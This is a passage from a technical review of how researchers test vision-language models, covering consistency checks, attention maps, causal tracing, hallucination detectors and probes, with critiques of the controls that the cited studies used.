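Repeating an experiment can reveal only errors that vary between runs. In the autism study, the simplest configuration gave the model the video and a list of behaviours and asked for a verdict. The model labelled 9 of the 31 typically developing children as autistic in all three runs, so a user who trusted every consistent verdict would have accepted all nine errors. Consistency is still useful evidence, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stay the same after small changes are more often correct.

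Khanbayov and Kurban study this problem in models that read charts. A common way to check such a model without knowing the right answer is to redraw the chart in other colours and styles and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that reads every value as twice its size will pass this check, because it makes the same error in every style. Khanbayov and Kurban propose also changing the data behind the chart in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. If the model reads a bar as 60 and the researcher adds 10 to the data, the model should now answer 70, whatever the bar's true height is.

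Suppose the true height is 30. The table compares the model's answer after each change with the answer a consistent reader would give.

| Misreading | First answer | New style | Data doubled | 10 added to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every value | 60 | expected 60, gives 60 | expected 120, gives 120 | expected 70, gives 80 |
| Adds 5 to every value | 35 | expected 35, gives 35 | expected 70, gives 65 | expected 45, gives 45 |

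Changing the style catches neither error, while each change to the data catches one. In general, let $e$ turn the true answer $a$ into the model's answer, and let $\varphi$ be the change that the edit should make to the answer. The error escapes exactly when the order of the two makes no difference:

$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)).$$

Changing the style doesn't change the correct answer, so $\varphi$ is the identity and the test misses every consistent error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that multiplying the data by a constant and adding a constant, used together, catch every error of the form $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$ except $e(a) = a$, which is the correct reading. The proof assumes that answers are compared exactly, but in practice they allow a 5% tolerance on numerical answers, so small misreadings can pass.

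Confused labels are harder to catch because swapping two labels doesn't expose the error if the model always mistakes each category for the other. Rotating every label by one place works better. On 150 real charts with six categories, rotation flagged 44.0% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the swap. The direction of this difference supports Khanbayov and Kurban's theory, but its eightfold size does not, although they say it matches their prediction. The theory predicts that a swap misses 48 of the possible label errors and rotation misses 6, which is a ratio of errors missed rather than cases caught.

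They also tested whether changing the data could catch errors that repetition misses, meaning wrong answers that stayed largely the same when they redrew the chart. This flagged 53.6% of those errors. The rest went undetected even though the researchers controlled every number behind the chart. The method also works only for figures that a program draws from known data.

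## Do attention maps and causal traces show what in an image drives the answer?

Researchers mostly use two methods to find which part of a picture led a model to its answer. An attention map shows how much weight the model gave each image patch while it produced the answer. A causal trace, the result of activation patching, shows how much the answer depends on the activations at a chosen place in the model. Both methods can give repeatable results that point to the wrong part of the picture.

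### Sharp attention and correct answers

To draw an attention map, researchers take the attention weights on the visual tokens, average them over attention heads and answer words, rescale them to add up to 1, and lay them over the image. A compact bright spot suggests the model has found what the question asks about. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such spots accompany correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

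They summarised the shape of each map in two numbers. One is the spatial entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s,$$

where $m_s$ is the share of attention on patch $s$. It is 0 when one patch gets all the attention and 6.36 when attention spreads evenly over LLaVA's 576 patches. The other number is a count of clusters. The team kept only the most attended patches, those in the top 30% of attention, and counted how many separate groups they formed on the grid.

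Neither the entropy nor the cluster measure predicted whether an answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, including POPE's adversarial questions and counting and spatial tasks, their correlations with correctness were -0.012 and 0.001, with both 95% intervals within 0.05 of zero. Mann and colleagues then looked for the best combination of attention features in each model and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in correctness that the features account for. The highest $R^2$ was 0.008 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.080 for PaliGemma and 0.007 for Qwen2-VL. An $R^2$ of 0.080 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so attention was weakly informative in PaliGemma and close to useless in the other two.

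Attention does carry some information about correctness, but not in a form that a person could read off a heatmap. A classifier trained on the attention in all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725. Probes on activations did much better on POPE, at least in two of the three models:

| Signal used to predict a correct answer (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
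| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on activations, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probes don't lead on every task. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the plain probability of the answer scored higher than the probe in PaliGemma (0.892 against 0.795) and Qwen2-VL (0.892 against 0.778).

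Attention can matter to the computation even though its shape doesn't predict whether the model answers correctly. When Mann and colleagues masked the most attended 30% of patches, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking that much of any image is likely to lower accuracy somewhat, so these drops should be compared with the drop from masking the same number of patches at random.

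The study tested the shape of attention using entropy and cluster counts, which are the same whether a tight cluster falls on the right object or the wrong one. In one example, PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster, but the model wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Sharp attention is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer, but the study doesn't establish whether attention to the right object makes a correct answer more likely.

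These results appear in two papers but should count only once. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three models, code repository and 3,090 questions as the other paper, and reports the same correlations to three decimals. Its nine authors include all seven from the other paper. The two versions differ on the probe's AUROC for PaliGemma on a set of 90 open-ended questions, which is 0.738 in one and 0.834 in the other. Both list an accuracy of 28.8% for Qwen2-VL, but only the fuller version explains that this figure is for counting only and that the model scored 87.4% on POPE.

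### From three runs to a recovered fraction

Causal tracing often uses a damaged copy of the image as its second input. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) applies this three-run procedure to the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the intact picture. The experimenter stores the activation at every layer and token and records the score, say 0.30.
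2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same picture with noise added, and the score drops to 0.10.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the noisy picture again, but the experimenter replaces one activation, at layer $l$ and token $t$, with the stored one from the clean run. The score rises to 0.24.

The causal effect of that activation is the restored share, also called the recovered fraction:

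$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.30 - 0.10} = 0.7.$$

The fractions for different tokens need not add up to 1, because several activations can carry the same information. A fraction can exceed 1 if the patch pushes the score past its clean value, or fall below 0 if the patch moves the score further from that value.

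Like the circuit-fit score that Wu and colleagues examined, this fraction becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. Suppose the clean score is 0.102 and the corrupted score is 0.100. A patch that raises the score by 0.01 then has an effect of 5, and one that lowers it by 0.01 has an effect of -5. In the example above, the same 0.01 increase would be an effect of 0.05. A single case like this can dominate an average. If nine traces give 0.1 and the tenth gives 5, the mean is 0.59, although none of the ten had an effect close to that.

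Experimenters handle tiny denominators in different ways. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, set every fraction below 0 to 0 and every fraction above 1 to 1. This prevents extreme fractions, but it also hides harmful patches and turns random scatter around zero into a small positive average. Discarding pairs whose gap is below a set minimum is cleaner, provided the minimum is large enough to prevent them. Experimenters can also divide the average gain by the average gap, so that no single pair has a tiny denominator.

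### Influential tokens outside the target

S and colleagues wanted to know whether the tokens with the largest causal effects lie on the object that the caption names. For each image they had a box around the target, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They measured how far each token's patch overlapped with the box by the Jaccard index of the two areas, known here as intersection over union (IoU), and correlated this overlap with the causal effect. Across 100 samples in CLIP, the correlation was 0.062. They then repeated the analysis on six larger models under two kinds of corruption, diffusion noise and blur:

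| Model | Runs | Correlation, diffusion noise | Correlation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 10 | 0.053 ± 0.033 | 0.052 ± 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 10 | 0.091 ± 0.042 | 0.029 ± 0.010 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10 | 0.042 ± 0.017 | -0.022 ± 0.005 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 0.051 ± 0.033 | 0.046 ± 0.000 |
| InternVL | 6 | 0.040 ± 0.022 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
| SmolVLM | 1 | 0.001 | -0.002 |

The "±" is the standard deviation across runs. S and colleagues print "± 0.0000" for SmolVLM, but they ran it only once, so there is no spread to measure, and they rightly claim nothing about its stability. The small deviations under blur are also weaker evidence than they look, because a fixed blur adds no random noise that could vary between runs.

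They conclude that a token can be causally important even if it doesn't lie on the object, and that the models may rely on information spread across the image. The correlations are consistently low, but other explanations would produce the same result.

The overlap measure itself is one of them. A patch is much smaller than most objects, so its IoU is tiny even when it lies entirely inside the object's box. For example, a patch inside a box 20 times its size has an IoU of 0.05. S and colleagues report a token with a causal effect of 0.718 and an IoU of only 0.049, which could well be a patch in the middle of the target. They also found influential tokens with no overlap at all, which patch size can't explain. Dividing the overlap by the area of the patch alone would avoid the problem with patch size.

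The correlation between causal effect and overlap with the object can also be low even when the cause lies entirely on the object. Suppose an image has 576 patches, the object covers 100 of them, and one patch on the object has all the causal effect. The correlation is then 0.09. If the object covers 20 patches, it is 0.22. A correlation near 1 would require every patch of the object to matter about equally, which we shouldn't expect if a model can recognise a shirt from part of it.

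Another measure from the same study suggests a stronger link between a token's influence and its overlap with objects, at least in LLaVA-1.5. S and colleagues report how many tokens are both among the most influential and among those with the most overlap, and their figures fit lists of ten tokens each. In LLaVA-1.5, two random lists of ten out of 576 would share 0.17 tokens on average, but the reported average is 2.02 under diffusion noise and 1.81 under blur. Part of the excess could arise because objects and influential tokens both tend to be near the centre of a photograph. In InternVL the average was below 0.1, so the models may differ more than the uniformly low correlations suggest. These results need some care because the study lists a negative Jaccard index for SmolVLM, which is impossible and probably a misprint.

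Information may indeed be spread out, because every layer of a vision encoder mixes information between patches through attention. By the later layers, the token at a given position no longer represents only the pixels there. A token over the background may contain information about the lady. The trace would then correctly identify this token as important, and the box would be the wrong thing to compare it with.

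The remaining explanation is that noise and blur damage the whole picture, so restoring a token may help by bringing back general signs of an ordinary photograph, wherever in the picture they are. Agreement between the two corruptions doesn't rule this out, because both damage the whole picture.

### What the corrupted input keeps

As with replacing a fork by a spoon or by noise, the choice of corrupted input decides what a trace tests. The common choices differ mainly in how much of the picture they leave alone:

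| Corrupted input | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Outlines, if the noise is weak | Fine detail everywhere |
| Diffusion noise | Outlines in the early steps | Contrast and detail everywhere, as the picture fades into noise |
| Blur | Layout and broad areas of colour | Edges, texture and lettering everywhere |
| Recoloured object | Shapes, positions and background | The colour of one object |
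| Mirrored image | Every object and its colour | Left and right, and any lettering |
| Matched safe and unsafe pair | The question and most of the scene | The detail that should decide the verdict |

The last three leave a realistic picture with a different correct answer, but they have limits too. Mirroring moves objects, so swapping a single token between a picture and its mirror image exchanges two different parts of the scene. Mirroring works better when all the visual tokens are swapped together, as Salazar and colleagues did.

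Salazar and colleagues show that the choice can reverse a conclusion. They studied how visual information reaches the last token, where Qwen3-VL-4B produces its answer. The last token can attend to the visual tokens directly, or it can attend to question tokens that have already absorbed information from the image.

To find out which route the model uses, they paired pictures that have different answers to the same question. They ran the model on one picture and, at every layer, replaced the activations of the question's tokens with those from a run on the other picture, so that the visual tokens supported one answer and the text tokens the other. When the question was what object a natural photograph showed, the answer followed the visual tokens in 96.7% of 61 pairs. When it was about the position of one object relative to another, the answer followed the text tokens in 91.4% of 959 pairs.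 The route also depended on the data. When the model had to say where in the picture an object was, the answer followed the text tokens in 89.9% of cases with natural photographs and in none with simple coloured shapes.

They then replaced the competing picture with random noise. When they inserted text-token activations from the original run, the model correctly named the object in a natural photograph in 81.9% of 144 cases. The text tokens were usually sufficient in this test, although they had seemed almost irrelevant in the test with the competing picture, which used the same model and task. A researcher who used only noise would have concluded that the text tokens carry the object's identity to the answer.

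The results of blocking attention are consistent with a backup route. Stopping the last token from attending to the image barely changed accuracy on any task. Stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on relations in natural photographs, but by only 2.7 points on naming objects. Salazar and colleagues conclude that adding noise and blocking attention show what a model could do, while paired pictures show what it normally does.

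The conclusion about noise and blocking is well supported. The conclusion about normal behaviour goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested, because the visual and text tokens normally come from the same picture and agree. The experiment made them disagree, and a model that relies more on the image in that case might still use both when they agree.

The scoring method also mattered. In the noise test on coloured shapes, where the answer had to be top, bottom, left or right, the average recovered fraction was 0.08 while accuracy was 100%. The model gave most of its probability to words such as "center", which were not among the options, but it always ranked the correct option above the other three. From the fraction alone, the text tokens would have seemed to hold almost no information about position.

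### One token or the whole sequence

In text-only models, experimenters often patch just the last token, since the answer comes from there. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found that this almost never changed the answer in VLMs. They used pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and inserted activations from a run on the normal yellow one. They patched near the layer where the score for the colour in the picture first overtakes the score for the usual colour. Across nine models with 100 pictures each, replacing the last token's activation changed the answer to the usual colour in 0–1% of cases, while replacing the activations of the whole sequence did so in 60–84%.

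Patching only the last token fails here because, in every later layer, that token attends to hundreds of unpatched visual tokens that still carry "blue". Their information soon overwhelms the activation patched in from the yellow banana. Patching a single visual token fails for a related reason, since its neighbours cover the same banana and also still carry "blue".

The success of patching the whole sequence can't confirm that the chosen layer is special, because the same thing would happen at any layer. In a standard decoder, each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's activations. Replacing all the activations at one layer therefore makes everything after it identical to the run on the yellow banana, including the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction in 900 patched runs. But they only inserted activations from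 normally coloured objects, so nothing in the patches favoured "blue".

Their comparison between kinds of token is more informative because it replaces only part of the sequence at a time. Replacing only the visual tokens produced 97–101% of the full effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in the smaller Qwen2-VL. Replacing only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers. This suggests that at the layers they tested, the colour information that decided the answer was still mostly in the visual tokens.

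Patching the last token works in the later layers of VLMs, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that it fails in these models is too general. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used recoloured objects from the same dataset, but kept the picture fixed and changed the question, asking either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" It then swapped activations at the last token between the two runs. Most of the effect built up in a stretch of layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network. By then, the last token already held the information needed for the answer, and few layers remained in which other tokens could override it.

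The choice of contrast affected this study too. Lietzow and colleagues identified the 2.5–4.8% of attention heads that influenced the model's answer. Removing the heads that promoted the switch changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. The selection was fairly stable. Repeating it on four fifths of the examples gave exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 attempts. When the researchers instead selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, removal affected 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the picture. The imbalance between the two kinds of answer remained, but its size depended heavily on what the researchers had varied.

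### Tracing a safety verdict

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to judgements that require both the image and the question. For example, the question "Can I cross the light now?" and a photograph of a traffic light are each harmless alone, but the right answer depends on the colour of the light. The researchers built 60 pairs with the same question and different pictures, and 57 with the same picture and one changed word in the question, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?". They kept a pair only if two annotators agreed that each picture and question was harmless alone and that one combination was safe and the other unsafe.

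The models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. From the two logits, the team computed

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

and then measured the recovered fraction of the difference in $P_{\text{safe}}$ between the two runs. They patched in both directions, safe into unsafe and unsafe into safe, at every decoder layer. In the picture pairs, they separately patched the visual tokens over the edited region, the key word of the question, and the last token.

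In all three models, patching the edited region had a substantial effect in early layers that faded to nothing, while patching the last token had no effect early and a strong one later. Patching the key word had little effect throughout. The team defines the handoff layer as the first layer at which patching the last token recovers, on average, more than half the difference. For the picture pairs, it was layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma 3, counting from zero. For the word pairs, it was 45, 19 and 26. Patching in the opposite direction shifted the handoff layer by at most two layers.

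Some handoff to the last token was inevitable, because the answer comes from that token's final activation. In the last layer, patching that token must recover everything, and patching any other token must recover nothing. The experiment's informative findings are how deep in the model the handoff occurs and how abrupt it is. In Gemma 3, the average recovery for picture pairs rose from 0.394 to 0.903 in a single layer. The handoff occurred at similar depths for pictures and words, which suggests that a shared late stage handles both, although the two sets used different instructions and images.

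The team then tried to change verdicts without using the matching example. They averaged the difference between safe and unsafe activations over all the other pairs and added this steering direction to the last token. In late layers, it shifted the verdict about as well as patching did, and sometimes too far, especially in InternVL3. When used as a readout, the same kind of direction predicted the model's verdict on the picture pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995 at the handoff layer. The median for 50 random directions was only 0.61–0.63, even though the team used whichever sign of each direction gave the higher AUROC. This control tests only the readout. Showing that steering depends on the content of the direction would also require adding random directions of the same length and measuring how far they shift the verdict.

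The experiment lacks a similar control for the edited region. In 46 of the 60 picture pairs, the image generator that made the edits also changed pixels outside that region. Patching the same number of visual tokens from another part of the picture would show how much of the effect comes from the traffic light rather than from these incidental changes.

The samples were also small and selected. A pair counted only if the model judged both pictures correctly, which left 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 pairs for the three models in the order above. Random guessing would pass 15 pairs on average, though a model that ignored the change would give both pictures the same verdict and pass none. The team also required a minimum gap in $P_{\text{safe}}$ but set it at $10^{-8}$, so a pair with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 would qualify. With 15 pairs, one or two such cases could move the average. Rerunning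 the analysis with a larger minimum gap would show whether the handoff layers depend on such pairs.

The selection matters for safety because it leaves out the unsafe combinations that a model called safe. The readout covered all pairs, and it matched the model's verdict more closely than the correct labels. Its AUROC against those labels levelled off at 0.75–0.82 for the picture pairs. A monitor built on it would mostly predict the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The models were also explicitly asked to classify, and the experiment didn't test whether the same activations determine how a model responds when a user asks whether it is safe to cross.

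## Do probes, detectors and learned features measure what their labels say?

A label such as "hallucination score" or "cutlery feature" is a claim about what a number measures. Such a claim can be slightly wrong. For example, the safety readout at the end of the last section tracked the verdict the model was about to give more closely than the correct verdict. Researchers usually check a label by measuring how well the number predicts the labelled property on new examples. But a number can predict the property well for other reasons, and finding those reasons requires controls beyond a single accuracy figure.

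### A word's place in the caption

Chen and colleagues compared seven hallucination detectors that score every object word in a caption and need only one run of the VLM. Two use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, and five use its activations or attention. They collected captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 photographs from COCO, where people have labeled the objects, and used CHAIR to decide which object words were hallucinations. As a baseline, they scored each object only by its position in the caption, so an object at the 60th token scores 60.

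| Score | What it uses | Average AUROC over six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | Probability of the chosen word | 70.3 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over all words | 71.9 |
| Contextual Lens (CL) | Similarity between the word's activation and the visual tokens | 73.2 |
| Internal Confidence (IC) | How well the visual tokens alone predict the word | 76.2 |
| GLSim | Similarity to the visual tokens and to the last token of the prompt | 79.5 |
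| PAS | Total attention to earlier caption words | 81.2 |
| SVAR | Total attention to the visual tokens | 81.3 |
| Position | Number of the token in the caption | 79.7 |
| Position divided by caption length | The same, as a fraction | 80.5 |

The best internal method scores 1.6 points higher on average than a word's position in the caption. Dividing the position by the caption's length halves the gap, but a system that flags words as the model writes them can't do this because the caption isn't finished.

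Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In both versions of LLaVA-1.5, relative position scored higher than all seven detectors. Some internal signals outperformed it in the newer models. SVAR reached 79.3 in Qwen3-VL and 81.0 in InternVL2, compared with 74.2 and 77.8 for relative position, and GLSim reached 80.2 in Gemma 4, compared with 72.7. However, GLSim was the worst of the seven in Qwen3-VL, at 64.7. A detector's performance on one VLM is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another.

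### Removing sentences and replacing them

Chen and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B. On that model, the scores of four detectors (CL, GLSim, SVAR and PAS) each had a correlation of at least 0.70 with a word's position in the caption. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so even a perfect detector would give higher scores to later words. The correlations therefore don't prove that the detectors rely on position.

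To find out whether position itself raises the scores, the team edited the captions. Suppose "spoon" appears in the sixth sentence.

1. They delete the five sentences before it, run the model over the shortened caption and record how far the score for "spoon" falls. Both the position of the word and the meaning of the preceding text have changed.
2. They put the word back in its original setting and replace the five sentences with text that would suit a caption but contains nothing about this photograph. The meaning has changed, but the position is roughly the same as before.
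3. They attribute to position the part of the fall in step 1 that doesn't occur in step 2: $$\text{share due to position} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}} - D_{\text{replace}}}{D_{\text{remove}}}.$$

If a score falls by 0.90 when the sentences are removed and by 0.30 when filler replaces them, position accounts for the other 0.60, or 67% of the fall. The measured share due to position was about 20% for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. IC didn't fall, as expected, because it uses only the visual tokens. The two probability-based scores stayed the same or rose when the words moved forward.

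The two highest shares probably arise because the attention weights at each position add up to 1. As a caption gets longer, its earlier words tend to take more of the attention and the image less, whatever the picture shows. PAS adds up the attention on the caption and SVAR adds up the attention on the image, so both partly measure how far into the caption a word comes. These two detectors also had the highest average AUROC in the table.

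The shares measure how much a score changes, so 98% doesn't mean that 98% of PAS's accuracy comes from position. The calculation assumes that the effects of position and meaning are additive, and that the filler has no effect of its own. The test covers only objects from the fifth sentence onwards, because earlier objects have too little text before them.

### What the detectors take from the image

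Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the hypothetical photograph swap in the first section. They kept each caption and its labels but gave the model a blank grey image. A detector that depends on the picture should then fail to tell real objects from invented ones. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, IC and the two probability-based scores dropped to chance or below, and CL and GLSim dropped to just above it. SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as with the real photographs. The results were mostly the same in the other VLMs, but in a few cases a detector depended on both position and the image.

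The grey image also served to sort the hallucinations by origin. If the model still predicts the same object word when the grey image replaces the picture, the error probably comes from the language prior. On these errors, every internal method beat both probability-based scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. This measure averages, over all thresholds, the share of flagged objects that are hallucinations, and its chance level is the overall hallucination rate. On errors that did depend on the picture, the probability-based scores performed about as well as the internal methods. The internal methods' advantage therefore came mostly from hallucinations that the model could have produced without the picture.

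An object's position in a caption predicts errors because VLMs usually begin with the obvious objects. The team reversed this order by asking for the smallest and hardest-to-see things first. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, below IC, CL and GLSim. To keep the comparison fair, the team scored only objects that the model mentioned under both prompts. The effect varied between models, but a blind user might well make this request.

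There is still good evidence that a model's internals contain information about hallucinations beyond position. Chen and colleagues combined the scores in a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability), fitted it on 5,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC was 0.51 with position alone and only 0.53 with SVAR and PAS added. Then adding CL and GLSim raised it to 0.61, adding IC raised it to 0.66, and adding the two probability-based scores raised it to 0.71. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. These results are for ordinary captions, and a regression that gives weight to position could lose accuracy when the order of description changes.

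### Information that is present but not used

Even a probe free of such shortcuts can mislead, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated this in a small vision transformer whose task was to count. Most VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder. This one had 12 layers and processed an extra token, CLS, alongside the image patches. A classifier took the answer from that token. The images contained one to ten black squares and rectangles aligned exactly with the patches, and the model counted them without error.

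The researchers trained probes to predict the total count from a single token. They also patched activations between pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe predict the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
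| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes, over 90% | Yes |

Someone with only the probe results would look for the count in the CLS token in the middle layers and in the object patches near the end, but changing the activations there doesn't affect the answer.

In the most surprising result, Huang and Chang took the square's middle-layer activation from the two-object run and put it into the run where the square was the only object. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the image still contained one object. The square's token therefore contained some information about the rest of the scene, but not an exact count. In an example with three objects, patching the rectangle's activation into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

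Two of the mismatches in the table partly follow from the design of the network. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so its output can't depend on the object patches in the last layer. Patching the CLS token in the middle layers fails because later layers overwrite it, much as happens when only the last token of a VLM is patched. Patching that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The weak probe results also don't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

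Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 image pairs, but they used very simple pictures and only one trained copy of one network. The study shows that probing and patching can disagree, but not how often they do so in a large VLM.

### A perfect probe that locates nothing

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on images changes how a model handles problems stated only in words. One of their models was Chameleon-7B, which converts images into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text. They compared a navigation task, in which the model decides whether a list of steps leads back to the start, with one that required evaluating logical expressions.

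To find where a model represents spatial content, one study trained a probe at each layer to distinguish activations on navigation prompts from activations on logic prompts. The probe's accuracy was 1.000 at all 32 layers. This is not evidence of where spatial reasoning happens, because a probe can separate the two tasks by vocabulary at any depth. The navigation prompts contain words such as "left" and "forward", while the logic prompts contain "True", "and" and "or".

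They also tried a much weaker probe, limited to a single direction. This was the average text embedding minus the average image embedding, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\|\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}\|}.$$

The value of $h \cdot v$ separated the two tasks perfectly at layer 5, where Zhang and colleagues' interventions also had their largest effect. They take this as a sign that the probe and the interventions agree. This agreement looks weak because, in the first seven layers, the single-direction probe was never more than about one standard deviation better than 22 random directions. The probe was also slightly more accurate on average in layers 7 to 15 (0.982) than in layers 0 to 6 (0.944).

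A better probe keeps the task fixed, so that differences in vocabulary between tasks can't explain its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used only navigation prompts, calculated the exact end point of each route, and trained probes to predict whether it was ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, accuracy was 0.842, compared with 0.67 for always giving the more common answer.

But a probe may still rely on simpler cues. In Emu3, another of their models, the same kind of probe reached 0.904, although the model answered only 12–18% of the navigation questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 encodes the end point but fails to use it. However, the probe worked best at Emu3's embedding layer, before the network has done much of the processing needed to follow a route, so it may have relied on which words the prompt contained.

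### Intervening on the direction

Removing the direction from the activations directly tests whether the model uses it. In Chameleon-7B, removing $v$ at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. Applying the same direction to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, changed navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points. These results are much stronger evidence than any of the probes because they connect the direction with the model's answers.

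Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so the test also needs random directions as controls. Matching their length to that of the text–image direction isn't enough, because removing the text–image direction takes away several times as much of the activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an average random direction carries about 1/4,096, or 0.02%, of an activation's squared length. The text–image direction carried 0.14% at layer 5, excluding the part that is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled up the random removals until they were equally large. The fall in navigation beyond the change in logic averaged −1.9 points across 20 random directions, with a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 15.2 points for the text–image direction.

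Adding the direction back had a less specific effect than removing it. One removal lowered performance by 13.2 points, and restoring the direction one layer later recovered 8.0 of them. But adding random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that some of the loss is recoverable, and they base their claim on the removals.

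The low accuracies also make it unclear what the removals did. The navigation questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. Chameleon-7B scored between 41% and 47% before any change, and the removals lowered its accuracy further. In Emu3, one removal lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 0.0%. If a removal erased only the route information, accuracy should move towards 50%. At 0.0%, Emu3 either chose the wrong answer every time or gave no valid answer. The logic task doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it requires different answer words.

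Counting valid answers, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) do in *Decodability is Not Causality*, would separate these cases. They instructed a text-only model, Gemma-2-9B, to give false answers about factual statements. They then took a probe that predicts "true" or "false" and used an SAE to split the probe's weight vector $w$ into features. They ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

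Removing features that ranked high in both lists reversed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Every answer was still "True" or "False". When the team ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The random control is also weak, because most SAE features are inactive on any given input and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Matching the amount removed, as Zhang and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

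### Which control catches which error

These cases call for different controls, since each one tests for a different mistake.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-feature baseline | Predicts the label from word position, vocabulary or question type | A shortcut that needs no knowledge of the model's internals | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
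| Random directions | Repeats the readout or removal with random directions, matched for the amount removed | Information that almost any direction carries, or damage that any removal causes | A direction with a real effect but the wrong label |
| Shuffled labels | Retrains the probe with randomly assigned labels | A probe that recognises individual examples | A shortcut linked to the true label |
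| Intervention on the same direction | Removes or adds the direction and observes the answers | Information that the model doesn't use | Uses for which the model has a backup route |

Researchers test probes on shuffled labels because a probe can have enough weights to memorise its training data. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any assignment of labels to 500 examples, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the labelled property. Accuracy on new data is better evidence, but many datasets contain several questions about each photograph. If the same photograph appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can use what it memorised about that photograph. To check for this, a researcher can give each photograph a random label, use that label for every question about it, and retrain the probe. If test accuracy is then above chance, the probe is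 relying on photographs it saw in training.

This control would not have caught the problem with the Chameleon probe. The probe's accuracy would have dropped to chance with random labels, and the vocabulary shortcut would have worked again once the real labels were restored. The right control for that probe was one that kept the task fixed.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

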